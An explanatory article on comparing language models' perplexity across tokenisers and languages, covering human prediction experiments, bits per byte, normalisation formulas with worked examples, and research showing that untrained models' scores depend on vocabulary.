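When the researchers first posted their results on an online forum, readers disagreed about how to interpret them. Some objected that the players were beginners. When people call a Go program superhuman, they compare it with professionals who have trained for years, whereas nobody has trained seriously at guessing tokens. One commenter argued that the brain may be very good at predicting language internally, but that people can't use this ability in an unfamiliar computer game. Another replied that the same objection would apply to any contest between people and machines, and suggested measuring how quickly players improve over several days.

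Another reader argued that prediction is the wrong skill to test. A robot trained to imitate tennis players reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, not when it can predict their next muscle movement. By the same argument, a language model reaches human level when judges can't tell its long texts from human ones. The researchers answered that they wanted to compare people and models on the task that models are trained for. A different commenter pointed out that if the task is to produce what people produce, people are by definition the best at it.

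Perplexity also rewards knowledge that is of little use for understanding a text. A writer can often say the same thing in several ways, and knowing which one the writer is likely to use lowers a predictor's perplexity. People could therefore understand writers better than GPT-3 does and still have a higher perplexity.

Shlegeris and colleagues point out that writing a coherent text takes only one reasonable continuation at each step, while prediction requires a probability for every plausible one. GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people do, although it was probably at least as good at guessing tokens. The experiments are good evidence that people with little practice predict the tokens of web text badly, but they do not measure how well people understand or write language.

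### Two older estimates of human perplexity

The experiments contradict a claim that people are better predictors than GPT-3. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. Both figures are per word, which avoids the problem of different tokenisers, but they come from different texts.

Shlegeris and colleagues traced the figure of 12 to a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, who had extrapolated it instead of measuring it. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate how human various sentences seemed, on a scale from 0 to 3, and fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of several language models. The best of these was a small model of an older type. They then extended the curve far beyond these models to the rating that human sentences had received, which gave a perplexity of 12. This result depends mostly on the shape of the curve, so it is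 no basis for a comparison with GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues also found no source for OpenAI's figure of 1 to 2 for human perplexity on LAMBADA, and suspect that it was a guess based on how Paperno and colleagues had selected the passages.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text one character at a time around 1950. From their guesses he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Converting this to a per-token perplexity requires the average length of a token, which was 4.5 characters in the web text that Shlegeris and colleagues used:

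per-token perplexity = 2^(bits per character × characters per token)

Shannon's lower estimate gives 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7 bits per token, or a perplexity of 6.5. His higher estimate gives 5.85 bits, or a perplexity of 58. The range is so wide because perplexity grows exponentially with bits per token. The range also depends on the tokeniser, and with the 6.63 bytes per token that SuperBPE averaged, the same guesses would give perplexities of about 16 to 390.

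The human perplexity in the second experiment was above Shannon's range, but the two results are hard to compare. Shannon wanted to know how predictable English is to an ideal predictor, and he used people as a stand-in. His players included his wife, Mary Shannon, and the engineer Barnard Oliver, who may have been more skilled or more practised than the players on the website. They also read a different text, a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Cover and King later asked people to bet on the next character and used their winnings to work out how much probability they gave it. This method produced a higher estimate than Shannon's, though it too penalises people who are bad at judging probabilities.

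### Why models now predict words better than readers

More recent evidence comes from reading studies, which do not require people to learn a tokeniser or state probabilities. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than readers do. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also gave surprisals that matched reading times better. From around 2022 the relationship reversed, as models began to assign high probabilities to words that still slowed readers down.

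Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to the models' long-term memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as many. Models also retain more of their training text than people do of what they read. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to give *Tupelo* a high probability, but many readers have never learned the name or have forgotten it. Larger models underestimate reading times most severely on proper names, which is consistent with this explanation.

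The other part of the explanation is short-term memory. A model can use every earlier word in a text, even those thousands of words back. When a passage occurs twice, models give the words of the second copy probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the first copy exactly.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and Oh and Linzen call for experiments that vary what readers know and how much they have to remember. They also propose training models on amounts of text closer to what people experience, and limiting how well the models can recall earlier words. Models trained on less text match reading times better, but researchers do not yet know whether such training would remove either of the models' advantages in memory.

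## Putting perplexities on a common scale

Sabrina Mielke, a computer scientist, explained in a 2019 blog post how to average log-likelihoods fairly when models have different tokenisers. As Schaeffer and Koyejo summarise her principle, a score is comparable if its divisor does not depend on how a model cuts up the text. The divisor must therefore be a property of the text itself, such as its number of words, characters or bytes. Mielke recalls in *Fair comparisons for generative language models* that she began the post in anger, after reading that different segmentations made a comparison with earlier work impossible.

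The principle works only if every model predicts the whole text. A model with a symbol for "unknown word" can predict that some rare word comes next without predicting which one. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues note in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) that replacing more words with this symbol artificially improves perplexity but makes the model less useful. Tokenisers that can fall back on single bytes avoid the problem.

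The total is also a slight approximation, because evaluators score only the canonical tokenisation. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) accepts this on the grounds that adding up the probabilities of all possible token sequences is infeasible.

### Formulas and a worked example

Let L be the negative log-likelihood of the whole text in nats. The three most common scores are

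word-level perplexity = exp(L / number of words)

bits per character = L / (ln 2 × number of characters)

bits per byte (BPB) = L / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Most programs report the average loss per token instead of L, so the usual way to calculate BPB is

BPB = (tokens / bytes) × (nats per token / ln 2)

The first factor depends only on the tokeniser and the text. The second is the base-2 logarithm of the per-token perplexity, so anyone who knows the two counts can convert a published perplexity. Word-level perplexity is the per-token perplexity raised to the power of tokens / words.

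Suppose two models score a text of 40 bytes and 7 words. Model A splits it into 10 tokens, with an average loss of 3.0 bits per token, and model B splits it into 8 tokens, with an average loss of 3.5 bits per token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 10 × 3.0 = 30 bits | 8 × 3.5 = 28 bits |
| Per-token perplexity | 2^3.0 = 8 | 2^3.5 = 11.3 |
| BPB | 30 / 40 = 0.75 | 28 / 40 = 0.70 |
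| Word-level perplexity | 2^(30/7) = 19.5 | 2^(28/7) = 16 |

Model B is the better predictor, although model A has the lower perplexity per token. Model B's total is 2 bits lower, so it gives the text four times the probability that model A does.

BPB and word-level perplexity always rank models in the same order on a given text, because both rise with the total loss. When one model scores several answers of different lengths, the two measures can rank the answers differently, because each answer has its own divisor. The size of the gap between models also depends on the unit. Model B's BPB is 7% lower than model A's, while its word-level perplexity is 18% lower. A claim that one model is 10% better than another is therefore hard to interpret unless the unit is given.

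For a set of documents, the evaluator divides the total loss by the total number of bytes. Averaging the documents' BPB values instead would give a short message as much weight as a book.

These scores compare combinations of a model and a tokeniser. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) argues that researchers should treat the tokeniser as part of the model, and that word-level perplexity cannot show whether a new design is better unless the models being compared use the same tokeniser. Researchers disagree about whether bits per byte favours some tokenisers.

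### From GPT-2's units to bits per byte

Researchers converted between units well before subword models became common. In 2013, for example, Graves used average word length to convert bits per character into word-level perplexity, as Schaeffer and Koyejo recount.

When Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-2 in 2019, each of the standard datasets already had its own unit, usually the word, the character or the byte. They divided the log-probability that GPT-2 gave to each dataset by the number of those units, which let them compare GPT-2 with earlier models that used different tokens. Readers could not compare results across datasets, however, because one result might be a perplexity per word and another might be in bits per byte.

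In 2020, BPB became the preferred measure for the Pile, a large collection of text for training and testing language models. DeepMind used BPB the following year to compare its Gopher model with models that had other tokenisers. The testing program that Biderman and colleagues maintain now reports BPB together with word-level and byte-level perplexity. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses BPB to compare models on a validation set for the open model OLMo 3. The set contains 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, academic papers and code.

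Some evaluators avoid the conversion when they can. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, introduce Paloma, a test of how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code. They recommend training all the models with one vocabulary, and use BPB only when that is impossible, such as when other developers have already trained the models.

A single average can also hide where two models differ. The evaluation tool in Marin, a project for developing language models, assigns each token's loss to the bytes that the token covers. It can then report the difference in BPB between two models for each part of a text, even if the models' tokens begin and end in different places.

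### A benchmark that uses Llama 3's tokens as the unit

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Taylor and McCoy posted a benchmark that keeps the familiar scale of per-token perplexity. They take Llama 3's tokeniser as the reference and convert every other model's perplexity with the formula

normalised perplexity = perplexity^(model's tokens / reference tokens)

They tested 18 open models from 2023 to 2025 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3's tokeniser splits the text into 288,768 tokens. Gemma's produces 2.1% more, Qwen's 3.5% more, DeepSeek's 5.7% more and Mixtral's 13.8% more.

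The adjustment swaps the order of four pairs of neighbouring models. For each pair, the table first lists the model with the lower unadjusted perplexity.

| Model | Tokens | Per-token perplexity | Normalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
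| Qwen 2.5 3B | 299,008 | 8.42 | 9.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 288,252 | 8.84 | 8.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

The formula follows Mielke's principle. The logarithm of a model's perplexity times its number of tokens is its total loss, so

ln(normalised perplexity) = total loss in nats / reference tokens

The divisor comes from a tokeniser, but it is 288,768 for every model, so it works as a fixed property of the text and the ranking must be the same as with BPB. Taylor and McCoy say their method assumes that a text contains the same amount of information however a tokeniser splits it. The formula doesn't need this assumption, since it only divides each model's own total by a common number.

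Normalised perplexities depend on the choice of reference tokeniser. With Mixtral's tokeniser as the reference, Llama 3.2 1B would have a normalised perplexity of 7.7 instead of 10.2, and the Mixtral models would keep their original scores. The headline result, that tokenisation changes perplexity by up to 21.6%, depends on both this choice and how well a model predicts. The 21.6% is for Mixtral 8x7B, while the figure for the larger Mixtral 8x22B, which has the same tokeniser, is 16.3%. The loss per token rises by 13.8% for both, but after exponentiation the percentage increase in perplexity is larger for the model with the higher loss.

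Once the scores were on one scale, Taylor and McCoy could look for patterns across model families. Among the 13 models that use all their parameters for every token, normalised perplexity roughly halved with each tenfold increase in parameters. Llama 4 Scout was an outlier. It uses about 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token, yet it predicted the text less well than Llama 3.2 3B, whose score was 8.08. Tokenisation cannot explain this, because the two tokenisers produce almost the same number of tokens.

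### Errors in the count

A correct formula gives a wrong result if the loss and the divisor cover different stretches of text. In the 40-byte example, suppose an evaluator scores only the first 8 of model A's 10 tokens, for a total of 24 bits, but still divides by 40 bytes. Model A's BPB falls from 0.75 to 0.60, so it now appears better than model B.

Cutting every document after a fixed number of tokens causes a similar problem. At the average token lengths Liu and colleagues measured, 1,024 tokens cover about 4,600 bytes with BPE and 6,800 with SuperBPE, so the two models would be predicting different texts. It is safer to cut the text at a fixed byte or character and then tokenise it.

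Programs may also drop tokens without the user noticing. All but one of the token counts in Taylor and McCoy's results are exact multiples of 512, which suggests that their software worked in blocks of 512 tokens and ignored an incomplete block at the end. The loss would be less than 0.2% of the text, too little to affect most of the ranking, but it could reverse the order of models as close as Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, at 7.75 and 7.76. The sample code in Hugging Face's documentation subtracts one token per window from its count, which makes little difference in a window of 1,000 tokens but would matter in a text of ten tokens.

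Some datasets contain text that earlier researchers altered to suit their own models. Many of the datasets on which Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 had unusual spacing, like LAMBADA's, or a marker in place of rare words. GPT-2 had little chance of predicting the marker, which occurred only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of its training text. The researchers reversed as many of these changes as they could, which lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5. They used only reversible conversions so that they could still calculate the log-probability of the original dataset. An irreversible change, such as putting everything in lower case, would make the text easier by removing some of what the model has to predict.

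Magnusson and colleagues give two further examples. The Penn Treebank, a set of newspaper articles from 1989, has a marker in place of uncommon words. A loading error in an earlier version of a Twitter dataset had turned emojis into hexadecimal codes, which changes the loss and the number of bytes. They also warn that differences in how people collected and processed texts can look like differences in subject matter. One model had a per-token perplexity of 14 on academic papers in one collection and 391,171 on academic papers in another.

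**Special tokens.** A model may also predict a marker for the end of the text, and evaluators must decide whether to count it. *Revisiting Syllables in Language Modelling and their Application on Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) counts the end as one extra unit in both the number of tokens and the number of characters. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) counts spaces and the end of each sentence. Either convention is fair if it applies to every model. In the 40-byte example, if an end marker added 2 bits to model A's total but was left out of the other model's, A's BPB would rise from 0.75 to 0.80 and the gap between the models would double. A marker at the beginning should add nothing to the loss, because the model does not have to predict it.

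**Context length.** Many documents are longer than the number of tokens a model can read at once, and the simplest solution is to cut them into separate windows. In an example from Biderman and colleagues, a model that reads 2,048 tokens at a time scores a 4,500-token document in windows of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens. The model has almost no preceding text to base its predictions on at the start of each window, so its loss there is high. Press and colleagues named this the "early token curse" in 2020. A model with a longer context needs fewer windows and so gets a better score, even if it is no better at using the same context.

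Overlapping windows reduce the difference. If the window moves forward by 512 tokens at a time, every window after the first scores 512 new tokens with at least 1,536 earlier ones as context. This takes up to four times as much computation as separate windows. Biderman and colleagues' program uses separate windows to save time, and they note that the problem shrinks as contexts get longer. Scores with different overlaps are not comparable, because a smaller step gives the model more context, which lowers its perplexity.

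The tokeniser also affects how much text fits in the context. A context of 2,048 tokens holds about 9,100 bytes at BPE's average token length and about 13,600 at SuperBPE's. Whether to correct for this difference depends on the purpose of the comparison. The extra text is an advantage to someone who uses the model, but it can mislead a researcher who wants to know which model makes better use of a given passage.

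Word-level perplexity is especially sensitive to how words are counted, because the word count is inside an exponent. If the 40-byte text has 7 words and a full stop, and an evaluator counts the full stop as an eighth word, model A's word-level perplexity falls from 19.5 to 13.5, which is below model B's 16 with the original count. To prevent such mistakes, PG-19, a dataset of books, has a fixed word count of 6,966,499 for its test set, and *Block-Recurrent Transformers* uses that figure for every tokeniser. *Mukayese* (2022), a set of Turkish language tests, similarly requires the same count for every model.

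Published figures do not always follow this rule. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* points out that a WikiText-2 perplexity in Hugging Face's documentation is an average over GPT-2's tokens, although the usual unit for that dataset is the word. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that several results reported as "bits per character" on enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia, are in bits per byte. The two units are almost the same for plain English but differ when a text contains many accented letters or other scripts.

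### Comparing languages

Dividing log-likelihood by the number of bytes or characters allows a fair comparison when all the models score the same text, but not when one scores English and another Chinese, because the same content takes different numbers of bytes and characters in different writing systems.

In UTF-8, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and most Chinese characters three. If a model were equally uncertain about each letter of a Russian text and an English one, its BPB on the Russian text would be close to half its BPB on the English one. Token counts vary even more. According to research that Schaeffer and Koyejo cite, the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

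Counting characters removes the effect of UTF-8 but leaves differences in spelling. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch*. Czech writes the final sound with one letter and German with four. Suppose the models assign each word a probability of 1/4096, or 12 bits. The Czech word then takes 4 bits per character and the German word only 2, although the models predict them equally well.

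Their remedy was to use translations of the same sentences and divide every language's loss by the length of the English version:

bits per English character = total loss in bits / characters in the English translation

The choice of English is arbitrary, because another reference language would multiply all the scores by the same constant. The ranking therefore depends on the total number of bits for the same content. They applied the measure to European Parliament debates in 21 languages, training a separate character-level model for each. The table shows results for six of these languages, with the size of the texts in millions of words and characters.

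| Language | Words | Characters | Bits per character | Bits per English character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 4.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.89 | 4.8 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Slovene | 0.64 | 3.8 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.88 | 4.9 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| German | 0.74 | 4.8 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Finnish | 0.52 | 4.2 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In bits per character, French seems easier to predict than English and much easier than Slovene. The French text is 29% longer than the Slovene one, so its loss is spread over more characters. When the loss for each language is divided by the same number, French is slightly harder than Slovene, and English is the easiest of the six languages. Dividing by words would be even worse than dividing by characters, because the Portuguese text has 71% more words than the Finnish one.

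Cotterell and colleagues found that languages with many word endings tended to have higher scores, and that this pattern disappeared when they reduced every word to its dictionary form. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 69 languages, mostly using Bible translations, but found no such link with word endings. The number of different words in a language's text predicted difficulty better.

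The larger study also had to deal with missing translations. If one language lacks a difficult sentence, its total loss will be too low. Mielke and colleagues therefore estimated two numbers together, the amount of information *n* in each sentence and the difficulty *d* of each language, so that

loss for a sentence ≈ n × exp(d)

A language that lacks a difficult sentence no longer seems easier, because the other translations show how much information that sentence contains.

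The loss may still be higher on a translation either because the model is worse or because the translation contains more information. English grammar, for example, usually requires a speaker to show whether a noun is singular or plural, while some other languages do not. Translators also add explanations and drop details. Cotterell and colleagues worried that translated text might be simpler than original writing, which would make the other languages look too easy compared with English, the original language of many of the speeches. Under the strictest controls, the 2019 study found that translated text differed from original text but was no easier to predict.

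Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) object to the idea that sentences with the same meaning carry the same information. Perplexity and bits per character measure how predictable a particular wording is, and a meaning can have many wordings. If one language has ten natural ways to express a sentence and another has two, even a perfect model will usually have a higher loss in the first language, because it has to predict which of the ten wordings the translator chose.

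## Whether bits per byte favours some tokenisers

Many researchers describe BPB as independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight examples. The 2020 paper on the Pile gives BPB's "invariance to different tokenization schemes" as a reason to prefer it. Pagnoni and colleagues, who built a model that reads bytes, called it a "tokenizer independent version of perplexity" in 2025. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described it as "vocab size-independent" in a 2026 program.

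These descriptions are right about the divisor, the number of bytes. But BPB also depends on the total loss, and the vocabulary affects that loss even before training.

### Earlier warnings

*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) reports that the choice of vocabulary affected word-level perplexity on the books of PG-19. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens built from PG-19 itself split the books into fewer tokens than a general vocabulary of the same size. Each token was harder to predict on average, but the total loss was slightly lower, and so was word-level perplexity.

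They don't say how large the effect was, but even a small change in loss noticeably changes word-level perplexity. Their largest model had a loss of 3.22 bits per token, or 4.73 bits per word, which is a word-level perplexity of 26.5. A vocabulary that reduced the total loss by 1% would lower the perplexity to 25.6. This was one reason they advised comparing designs only with the same tokeniser.

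Magnusson and colleagues, who prefer a single vocabulary for all models, gave a different reason for caution in Paloma. Dividing by bytes does not correct for the probability a model gives to tokenisations other than the canonical one. If a model gives some probability to splitting *raining* into *ra* + *in* + *ing*, that probability doesn't count, and a model with more possible tokenisations may lose more. They expected the error to be small, and cited research that typically found a difference below 0.5%.

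Schaeffer and Koyejo recount a third warning, from Delétang and colleagues in 2024. A larger vocabulary has two opposite effects on the loss, because it gives the model fewer tokens to predict but more options for each one. Delétang and colleagues expected these effects to cancel, but found that how well their models compressed text changed with the vocabulary.

### Scoring models that have learned nothing

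Schaeffer and Koyejo separated these two effects from everything else by calculating the BPB of untrained models. Because such a model gives every token the same probability, every token costs the same number of bits:

BPB of an untrained model = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(vocabulary size)

They built a BPE vocabulary of about a million tokens from 10 gigabytes of English web pages. BPE adds one token at a time, so stopping early gives a vocabulary of any smaller size. They counted how many tokens each vocabulary produced on a separate gigabyte of text. The table shows the smallest vocabulary, the largest, and the one with the lowest BPB.

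| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.50 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.09 | 3.93 |

None of these models has learned anything, yet their BPB differs by a factor of more than two.

The two effects don't cancel because they change at different rates. Each doubling of the vocabulary adds exactly one bit to every token. For BPB to fall, the number of tokens must fall by a larger factor than the bits per token rise. The first merges achieve this because they join letters that often occur together. Later merges mostly add rare words, which shorten only a few passages, while the extra bit applies to every token. When the vocabulary grows from 24,114 tokens to a million, the bits per token rise by 37% but the number of tokens falls by only 12%.

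The differences in BPB reflect how well these models actually predict English. With the vocabulary of 24,114 tokens, an untrained model gives the string " the" a probability of 1 in 24,114, assuming it is a single token. With a vocabulary of 256 bytes, the same string takes four tokens and has a probability of about 1 in 4.3 billion. BPE puts common strings into the vocabulary, so even a model that picks tokens at random will produce common strings more often than rare ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe this as learning by the tokeniser and model together, even though the model itself has learned nothing.

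A tokeniser that learns nothing from text gives no such head start. Suppose it cuts text into blocks of *k* bytes and its vocabulary contains all 256ᵏ possible blocks. A model that gives every token equal probability needs 8*k* bits for each *k*-byte token, so the BPB is 8 for every *k*, however large the vocabulary.

A real network starts with random weights, so its initial probabilities are not exactly equal. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate that, with modern methods of setting those weights, the randomness adds very little to the loss. In their example, it adds 0.0045 bits to a loss of 15 bits per token.

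### Other languages, code and SuperBPE

The vocabulary size with the lowest untrained BPB varies greatly between kinds of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo built a separate tokeniser for each row of this table.

| Text and tokeniser | Vocabulary size with lowest BPB | Lowest BPB | BPB at largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, BPE | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French, BPE | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
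| Russian, BPE | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Hindi, BPE | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Chinese, BPE | none found | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Code, BPE | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| English, SuperBPE | about 34 million | 2.04 | 2.04 |

The largest size was about a million tokens for most rows, 262,144 for Hindi and 67 million for SuperBPE. Since languages differ in how many bytes they use per character, only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

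The results for Hindi and Chinese probably depend on how BPE divides text into chunks before it starts merging. All these BPE tokenisers used GPT-2's rule, which doesn't count Hindi vowel signs as letters and so splits many words at them. Even with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the Hindi tokeniser averaged only about four bytes per token, little more than one character. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the chunks are longer and BPE can keep making useful merges. BPB for Chinese was still falling very slightly as the vocabulary neared a million tokens.

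SuperBPE, a tokeniser by Liu and colleagues that can merge across word boundaries, lowers the BPB of untrained models more than BPE does. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's version, the first 262,144 tokens are the same as in ordinary BPE, and merges across words begin after that. SuperBPE had the lower BPB at every larger vocabulary size up to a million tokens, where the BPE test ends. At a million tokens, its BPB was about 2.19, compared with 3.93 for BPE.

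Liu and colleagues released two tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each, and these differed by 0.88 BPB on the same English text. Each token takes the same number of bits in both because their vocabularies are the same size, so the whole difference comes from SuperBPE's longer tokens.

### Three properties that no metric can combine

A different metric might seem to offer a way out. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that any replacement would have to give up something else. They consider three properties that one would want a metric to have:

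- **Truth scores best.** With a given tokeniser, a model gets the best expected score only if it gives every text its true probability.
- **Equal predictions tie.** Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, even if they tokenise it differently.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokeniser.

No metric has all three properties if the untrained models of two tokenisers make different predictions.

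For example, suppose that only four texts exist: *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. Tokeniser 1 has two tokens, *a* and *b*, so its untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/4. Tokeniser 2 also has the token *ab*. Its untrained model gives the text *ab* a probability of 1/3, and each of the other texts 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The rest of the probability goes to token sequences that are not the canonical tokenisation of any of the four texts. Rescaling these four probabilities to add up to 1 gives 1/2 for *ab* and 1/6 for each of the others.

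The proof then takes five steps:

1. Suppose that the four texts are equally common. The untrained model of tokeniser 1 then gives every text its true probability.
2. Build a new model that uses tokeniser 1 but gives the texts the same probabilities as the untrained model of tokeniser 2. The chain rule makes this possible. For example, the new model can give *a* a probability of 2/3 as the first token and then give *b* a probability of 3/4, which makes 1/2 for *ab*.
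3. If truth scores best, the new model must score worse than the untrained model of tokeniser 1, because both use the same tokeniser and only the untrained model's probabilities are true.
4. If equal predictions tie, the new model must get the same score as the untrained model of tokeniser 2.
5. The untrained model of tokeniser 2 therefore scores worse than that of tokeniser 1, so untrained models do not tie.

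With log-likelihood as the score, the untrained model with tokeniser 1 has an average loss of 2 bits per text, and the one with tokeniser 2 has 2.19 bits. If *ab* made up half of all texts and each other text a sixth, the losses would be 2 and 1.79 bits, and the order would reverse. A vocabulary therefore lowers the loss when its tokens match strings that are common in the text.

The general proof replaces the four texts with all texts of a fixed length in bytes. It assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities, which may not be true of a particular network. Each metric has to give up at least one property:

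| Metric | Truth scores best | Equal predictions tie | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | Yes | No | No |
| BPB | Yes | Yes | No |
| BPB minus the untrained model's BPB | Yes | No | Yes |

BPB is neutral in the sense that equal predictions tie, but not in the sense of giving every tokeniser the same starting point.

Subtracting the untrained score would equalise the starting points, but it would also penalise good tokenisers. Suppose a BPE model and a SuperBPE model make identical predictions after training, but the SuperBPE model's untrained score was 0.88 BPB lower. After the subtraction, the SuperBPE model would appear to be 0.88 BPB worse. The adjusted score is a reasonable measure of how much each model improved during training, but it is misleading if used to compare how well they now predict text.

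### Normalising by token frequency

Some researchers use a metric that compares each model with a simple reference model of its own. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, proposed dividing the probability of each token by its frequency, which is its share of all the tokens in the text collection. A model that always uses these frequencies and ignores the context is called a unigram model. As a loss, the metric is

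unigram-normalised loss = −(1 / number of tokens) × sum of ln [p(token | earlier tokens) / frequency of token]

This is the model's average loss per token minus that of the unigram model. It is zero for a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, and negative for one that uses the context to predict better.

The metric is partly meant to stop models from scoring well just because a text is full of common tokens. One test sentence in the Penn Treebank, where *N* replaces numbers, consists almost entirely of *N*, *to* and *days*. It had the second-lowest perplexity of all the test sentences but ranked 166th after normalisation.

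The other purpose is to compare models with different vocabulary sizes. Roh and colleagues argue that their metric is independent of vocabulary size. If a new vocabulary replaces a word with either of two equally likely variants, the model's probability might fall from 0.02 for the word to 0.01 for each variant. Each variant would also be half as frequent as the word was, so the ratio of probability to frequency would stay the same. In a test on a vocabulary of 44,000 words, they removed rare words step by step and found that the normalised metric changed less than ordinary perplexity did.

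However, subword tokenisers differ mainly in where they cut text, and neither the argument nor the test involves such differences. In the " tokenisation" example, model A gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5, and model B gives the single token 0.01. Suppose that " token" makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens, "isation" 1 in 2,000, and " tokenisation" 1 in 100,000. Model A's probabilities are 200 and 1,000 times the tokens' frequencies, an average gain of 8.8 bits per token. Model B's is 1,000 times the token's frequency, a gain of 10.0 bits. Model B appears better, although both models give the string the same probability, 0.01.

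Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the problem by rewriting the loss, here in bits:

unigram-normalised loss = bytes per token × (model's BPB − unigram model's BPB)

The tokeniser affects all three quantities on the right-hand side. In particular, the loss is still an average per token, which is the problem BPB was meant to solve. In the theorem's terms, unigram models all score zero whatever their tokeniser, but models with different tokenisers get different scores even when their predictions are equal.

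Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, used this loss to work out how large a vocabulary should be. They trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, excluding vocabulary parameters, and tried vocabularies of about 4,000 to 96,000 tokens at each model size. They concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies, and estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

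They gave two reasons to trust the normalised loss. First, when they varied only the vocabulary, models with higher per-token loss did better on seven tests, whereas lower normalised loss went with better results, as it should. This is evidence that normalised loss improves on per-token loss, but not that it is better than bits per character. Second, normalised loss had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their models.

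Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published graph and found that this correlation comes almost entirely from model size. Larger models score better on both metrics, so the two correlate when all sizes are graphed together. But the metric is meant to compare vocabularies for a model of a given size. Within single sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted each size's average from both metrics, the overall correlation fell to 0.057.

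A researcher would choose a different vocabulary depending on which measure they used. For every model size, bits per character was lowest with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens. The normalised loss was lowest with vocabularies of between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, and the best vocabulary size did not rise steadily as the models grew.

Tao and colleagues also tested their recommendation by training two larger models, one with the usual vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and one with the 35,000 that their formula predicted to be best. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 47.9% to 48.5%. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider this weak evidence. Each vocabulary had only one model, and none of the gains on individual tests was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the difference. The formula predicts almost no difference in loss between the two vocabularies.

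They also found an error in the published code, which in one step used the vocabulary size divided by 1,000. With the actual token counts, the predicted best size for this model fell to about 20,000. The exact sizes that Tao and colleagues recommend are therefore doubtful. But their experiments give some support to larger vocabularies, since bits per character was lowest with the largest one.

### How much of the head start survives training

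The differences between untrained models are far too large to stay the same size after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed trained models that Clara Meister released in 2026, which differ mainly in their tokenisers. The model with the worst tokeniser, an outlier, had a BPB of 0.840 on held-out text, and the second worst had 0.749. The untrained gap between the released BPE and SuperBPE tokenisers was 0.88, which is larger than either score. Two models at this level could not differ by that much, because BPB cannot fall below zero.

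The disadvantage of a large vocabulary should shrink especially quickly during training. A vocabulary of a million tokens hurts an untrained model so much because the model gives every rare word the same probability as " the". The model can learn which tokens are rare from their frequencies alone, without understanding context. It can then give rare tokens very little probability, so they hardly affect its predictions for common ones.

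Tao and colleagues' trained models fit this explanation. Their bits per character was lowest with a vocabulary of about 96,000 tokens, while untrained models did best on English with about 24,000. If the head start determined the ranking after training, the smaller vocabulary should have done best. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different collections of text, and a larger vocabulary also gave the trained models more parameters. Similarly, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Text Compression* that the choice of tokeniser had a negligible effect on trained models' performance on English tasks, though it mattered more for multilingual ones.

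The remaining effect may not be zero. Researchers often compare models whose BPB differs by only a few hundredths, so even a small part of the original gap could change their ranking. The risk is probably greatest when models have had little training and when their tokenisers differ greatly. A byte-level model starts training at 8 BPB and has to learn common words that a BPE model already has in its vocabulary.

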